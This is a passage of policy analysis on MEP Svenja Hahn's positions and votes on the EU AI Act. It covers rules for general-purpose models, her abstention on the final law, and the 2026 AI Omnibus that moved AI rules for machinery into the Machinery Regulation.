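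The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, so the law kept the three governments' idea as a way to meet legal duties rather than a replacement for them.

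The duty to inform downstream companies resembles Hahn's 2022 proposal, but the lower tier lacks the cybersecurity duty she wanted for all general-purpose systems. On cybersecurity she had been closer to Hacker, who wanted stricter rules and called the basic duties "toothless", than to her own party.

### Risk in the model or in its use

Hacker's main argument for duties on model makers is economic. If the law exempts them, every company that builds on a model has to deal with its faults separately, which costs more than fixing those faults once at the source. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, added that self-regulation would shift costs and liability from the biggest AI companies to public agencies and smaller firms. He also asked how a code could be mandatory if nobody could enforce it.

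This argument is especially uncomfortable for Hahn because she wanted to protect smaller firms. Under her 2022 amendment, a ten-person company that adapted a large American model to sort job applications could become the provider of a high-risk system. The company would then have to account for the quality of training data it had never seen, using only the information the model's maker could share without revealing trade secrets.

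Industry groups thought even the compromise went too far. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, called it a showcase success at the expense of the economy and complained that the law now regulated general-purpose models as a technology, whatever their application. During the deadlock, Bitkom had argued that a model's size does not measure its risk and that its maker can't foresee everything others will do with it. The German AI Association welcomed the agreement overall and wanted duties divided fairly between model makers and the companies that build on their models, but it doubted that computing power was a good test when developers were moving towards smaller models.

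Hacker thought the threshold was too high, since in December 2023 perhaps only GPT-4 and two or three other models exceeded it. He suggested 10^24. Both sides doubted the threshold, but they disagreed about whether the law should regulate a model at all before anyone has chosen a use for it.

The evidence on cost mostly supports those who wanted duties for model makers. Hacker cites an estimate by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, that compliance would add about 1% to the cost of developing a model such as those then behind ChatGPT or Bard. This was a forecast from before any company had to comply, but the expert in the Science Media Center briefing similarly judged that compliance costs are no great problem for large companies or for start-ups that train advanced models, but are a considerable hurdle for smaller firms, especially those with high-risk systems. Hahn's worry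 about burden was therefore better founded for the high-risk rules than for the rules on models.

In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), downstream companies working with high-risk systems reported difficulty getting the information they needed to comply, particularly when using open-source models. The sample can't establish how common this is, but the reports are consistent with the concern that a company can't easily document a model somebody else built.

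Whether the risk lies in the model or its use seems to depend on the harm. Hahn and Bitkom have a good case that the risk of unfair hiring lies in its use, because the same model may treat applicants fairly with one set of instructions and unfairly with another, and the company that writes the instructions is best placed to test the result. But if a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, its maker can test for those abilities before release, while a criminal who uses it will not carry out a risk assessment. A law that covers only use may then have no responsible company downstream to regulate.

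## Her abstention on the final law and her part in revising it

Hahn supported Parliament's draft of the AI Act but abstained on the final law. IMCO and LIBE adopted the draft on 11 May 2023 by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). Hahn was one of 14 Renew members who voted for it, while Andrus Ansip, Dita Charanzová and Morten Løkkegaard, also of Renew, abstained. In ALDE Party's *Svenja Hahn liberals make mark on AI Act*, Hahn praised the draft for its "clear liberal handwriting" and said it defied "left-wing fantasies of over-regulation".

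In December 2023, after negotiators reached a deal, Reuters reported Hahn as saying that 38 hours of talks had managed to "prevent massive overregulation of AI innovation". She did not say who had wanted the overregulation. The Council can hardly have wanted it for general-purpose models, since Germany, France and Italy had opposed binding rules for them. Some of what the negotiators prevented was therefore probably in Parliament's own draft, which Hahn had voted for. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a negotiator can vote for a committee draft as an opening position while hoping to lose parts of it.

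Technology companies' representatives were less relieved. Daniel Friedlaender of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told Reuters that speed seemed to have prevailed over quality, "with potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy".

IMCO and LIBE approved the negotiated text on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Table.Media reported only the totals, which do not show whether Hahn had already withdrawn her support. She had done so by 13 March. The full Parliament passed the law that day by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and Renew's members voted 80 to 2 in favour, with 7 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

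The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists Hahn among the seven. Four were her FDP colleagues Andreas Glück, Michael Kauch, Moritz Körner and Jan-Christoph Oetjen. The other two were Yana Toom from Estonia and Engin Eroglu, a German member of the Free Voters. Eroglu chairs the party's branch in Hesse, according to FREIE WÄHLER Hessen's *Unsere Kinder sind keine Versuchskaninchen für KI-Konzerne!*. Members who press the wrong button can register a correction, but Hahn did not register one.

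Körner, Oetjen and Toom had also voted for the draft in committee. The three Renew members who had abstained in May 2023 all voted for the final law. Liberals who disliked the draft evidently accepted the final law, so worry about regulation alone does not explain why Hahn moved from support to abstention.

### Possible reasons for the abstention

Hahn does not appear to have published a reason for abstaining. In Renew Europe's press release on the day of the vote, she named the risk classification, the sandboxes and the definition of AI as successes. She said she had "strived for an even more innovation-friendly regulation", but that it was important for developers to have a legal framework now. She didn't mention that she had abstained, and anyone who read only the press release would probably assume she had voted in favour.

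The statement suggests that regulatory burden was the reason. Others who shared this concern were also lukewarm about the law. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2024) called it a compromise with acceptable elements, but criticised the requirements for high-risk uses, the criteria for regulating general-purpose AI and even the definition that Hahn counted as a success.

However, regulatory burden does not easily explain why she changed her vote, because the draft she supported in May 2023 put heavier duties on most makers of general-purpose models than the final law did. Burden could still be the explanation if she accepted the draft only as a starting point and then judged that the talks had not improved it enough.

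Surveillance fits the timing of her abstention better. Between the two votes, Parliament gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition, and in January 2024 Hahn protested against the rules on searching recordings. Patrick Breyer, who had campaigned with her for a ban, also voted for the draft and then voted against the law. But Hahn's statement on the day of the vote does not mention surveillance, which would be odd if it were her main reason for abstaining.

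Her party probably influenced her abstention too. All five FDP members abstained, and the same five, again with Eroglu, had abstained minutes earlier on the European Media Freedom Act, an unrelated law. They seem to have voted as a delegation. The German government had announced its approval of the AI Act on 2 February, according to SPD-Fraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), so voting against the law would have meant opposing a compromise that FDP ministers had just accepted. Abstaining allowed the party's MEPs to avoid that without endorsing the law.

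Abstaining also let Hahn register her dissatisfaction without putting the law at risk, since it passed by 477 votes. The result doesn't show what she would have done if her vote had been decisive.

### The AI Omnibus

Hahn got a chance to change the law less than two years later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards for meeting them were late, and some countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce them. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than the Commission expected, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026).

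The Commission wanted the transition period to begin only once standards or similar tools were available, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. It also wanted to stop requiring companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. It estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of them from ending that requirement. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

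According to Stieffatre, in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*, Parliament again gave the file to IMCO and LIBE, and Renew again appointed Hahn as its IMCO shadow rapporteur. Another Renew member again led for LIBE, this time Michael McNamara of Ireland. The line-up was now more favourable to someone who wanted lighter rules. The IMCO rapporteur was Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP who had voted against the draft AI Act in committee in 2023. Brando Benifei, who had held that post during the original negotiations, was now a shadow.

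The committees adopted their position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They accepted the delay but preferred fixed dates, as did the Council. They also went beyond the Commission's proposal by reducing the AI Act's requirements for products already covered by their own safety laws. In *Renew delivers nudification ban and simplified AI Rules* (Petre, 2026), Hahn called the position "a major win for European businesses and jobs" and said that ending "unnecessary double regulation of industrial AI" had been her priority.

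### One saw, two laws

An AI system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, or because it is part of a product, usually as a safety component. In the second case, the product must fall under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and need an outside assessment.

Annex I has two sections. Manufacturers of Section A products, which originally included machinery, toys and medical devices, have to comply with both the AI Act and the product's own safety law. Manufacturers of Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, mostly follow only the product law, but the Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under that law. The "Annex I merger" that Hahn supported would have brought Section A products under the Section B arrangement.

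Suppose a company makes a factory saw with a camera that uses machine learning to recognise a hand near the blade and stop the motor. Suppose also that an outside body has to assess the camera system, so it counts as high-risk.

- Under the 2024 law, the saw has to meet the Machinery Regulation, which covers hazards such as the blade and the controls. The camera system also has to meet the AI Act. The company must check, for example, that its training images include enough gloved hands, and it must keep technical documentation, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.
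- Under the merger, the company would look only to the Machinery Regulation. It would still have to check its training images if the Commission wrote that requirement into the machinery rules, but the AI Act would no longer impose it directly.

Hahn was right that two laws covered the same safety device. The original Act already allowed the company to combine the documentation and include the AI requirements in the machinery assessment, so it did not need two complete inspections, although the term "double regulation" can suggest that it did. The company would still have had to reconcile two sets of definitions and standards, which can be expensive for a small manufacturer.

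The cost is uncertain. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology industry association, put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer at up to €600,000 in the first year. In its impact assessment for the original Act, the Commission had estimated a maximum compliance cost of €10,000, although it later conceded that several of its figures could be too low. The two estimates may not cover the same costs, but a sixtyfold difference is a good reason not to rely on either. The Commission's estimate of savings from the Omnibus does not cover the merger, which was not in its proposal.

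### The dispute over protection

Hahn defended the merger in *Simplifying AI without reducing protection* (Hahn and Voss, 2026), an article she wrote with Axel Voss, who had drafted the AIDA report and was now the EPP's shadow rapporteur in LIBE. They denied attacking protections for consumers or workers. They presented the merger as a response to international competition, in which they said layers of regulation were weakening Europe.

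BEUC, the European consumer organisation, took the opposite view of the special arrangement for machinery that the negotiators eventually agreed. According to Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, it objected that machines would escape supervision under the AI Act even though their failure could hurt people. BEUC also worried about a clause that lets the Commission limit the Act's reach in other sectors without a new law, which it saw as a back door to further deregulation.

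Hahn and Voss have a reasonable case on the saw. The danger is physical injury, which machinery law exists to prevent, and inspectors who know saws may be better at judging a hand detector than a general AI authority. If the Commission copies the AI requirements into machinery law in full, workers should be about as well protected as before.

Their argument is weaker for some other products in Section A. An AI system that examines photographs of moles might miss more cancers on dark skin because its developer trained it mostly on images of pale skin. The AI Act requires the developer to look for this kind of bias in the training data. EU medical device law requires evidence that the product works, but has no comparable rule on training data. Moving such a system out of the AI Act could therefore remove this protection unless lawmakers first added it to the medical rules. Niestadt reports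 a similar warning from the Standing Committee of European Doctors that changes to laws such as the Medical Devices Regulation could stop the AI Act's safeguards from applying.

Whether the merger reduces protection therefore depends heavily on what the Commission writes into each product law and when. Hahn and Voss could promise that this was the intention, but the merger left much of that work for later.

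### The May 2026 agreement

National governments did not want to go as far as Parliament. In their March position, they asked the Commission only for guidance to help companies deal with overlapping product laws. Talks broke down in late April, days after Hahn and Voss's article appeared, because the negotiators could not agree on this question. They reached a deal on the night of 6 May.

The deal moved only machinery from Section A to Section B. The saw's manufacturer will therefore follow the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation. But as a safeguard, the Commission must add to the machinery rules the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the final text. These additions should apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for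 AI exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026).

This is more specific than the usual duty under Section B to take the AI Act into account, and it answers part of BEUC's objection. In its announcement, Renew described machinery as excluded from the AI Act "altogether". That is roughly true of the Act's direct requirements, but it leaves out that most of the important ones are supposed to reappear in machinery law.

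For medical devices, toys and the remaining products, the Commission can set aside particular AI Act requirements where the product law already gives equivalent protection. Under recital 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it must ensure that the overall level of protection does not fall. BEUC's "back door" is therefore subject to a legal condition, although the Commission will be the first to judge whether it is met. Taylor Wessing, in *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expects these decisions by August 2027.

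The final text also narrows what counts as a safety component. Software that only optimises performance or makes a product more convenient does not perform a safety function merely because it runs inside a regulated machine. If the saw had a second AI system that adjusted the cutting speed to save electricity, its maker could more easily argue that this system was not high-risk. The change applies across product sectors, so it may help some companies that did not benefit from the machinery exception.

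Several other changes affected matters Hahn had worked on:

- High-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring software, have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. Those built into products have until 2 August 2028, a year longer.
- Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up the sandboxes that Hahn had counted among her successes, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*.
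- The Act now bans AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and for making child sexual abuse material. Renew had pushed for the ban on "nudifiers", and McNamara was its main spokesperson on it.

In *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to “nudifiers”* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026), Hahn called the deal a step in the right direction. She said that Parliament's negotiators had wanted the machinery solution for more sectors, but that this was "unfortunately not possible with the member states". She had blamed member states in similar terms for the loss of the facial recognition ban. This time, the Council's position in March and the failed talks in April support her explanation well. DIGITALEUROPE was also pleased about machinery but disappointed about medical devices, whose makers would still face overlapping obligations.

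Digital rights groups wanted Parliament to reject the deal. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argued that reopening the law this way would leave EU digital rules permanently exposed to pressure whenever safeguards became inconvenient. The concern about precedent seems fair, since legislators were rewriting requirements before any company had to follow them. But the missing standards were a real problem, because enforcing the rules on time would have required companies to comply without the tools lawmakers had promised them.

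Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, a much narrower margin than in 2024. In the Renew group, 57 members voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained (HowTheyVote.eu, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). Many of the group's French members abstained (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*). The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk requirements would have started to apply.

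The delay also affects Hahn's other cause, since it postpones the limits on police searches of recorded footage, which she had found too weak. In her published statements on the committee vote and the May deal, she discusses red tape, legal certainty and competitiveness, but not this postponement.
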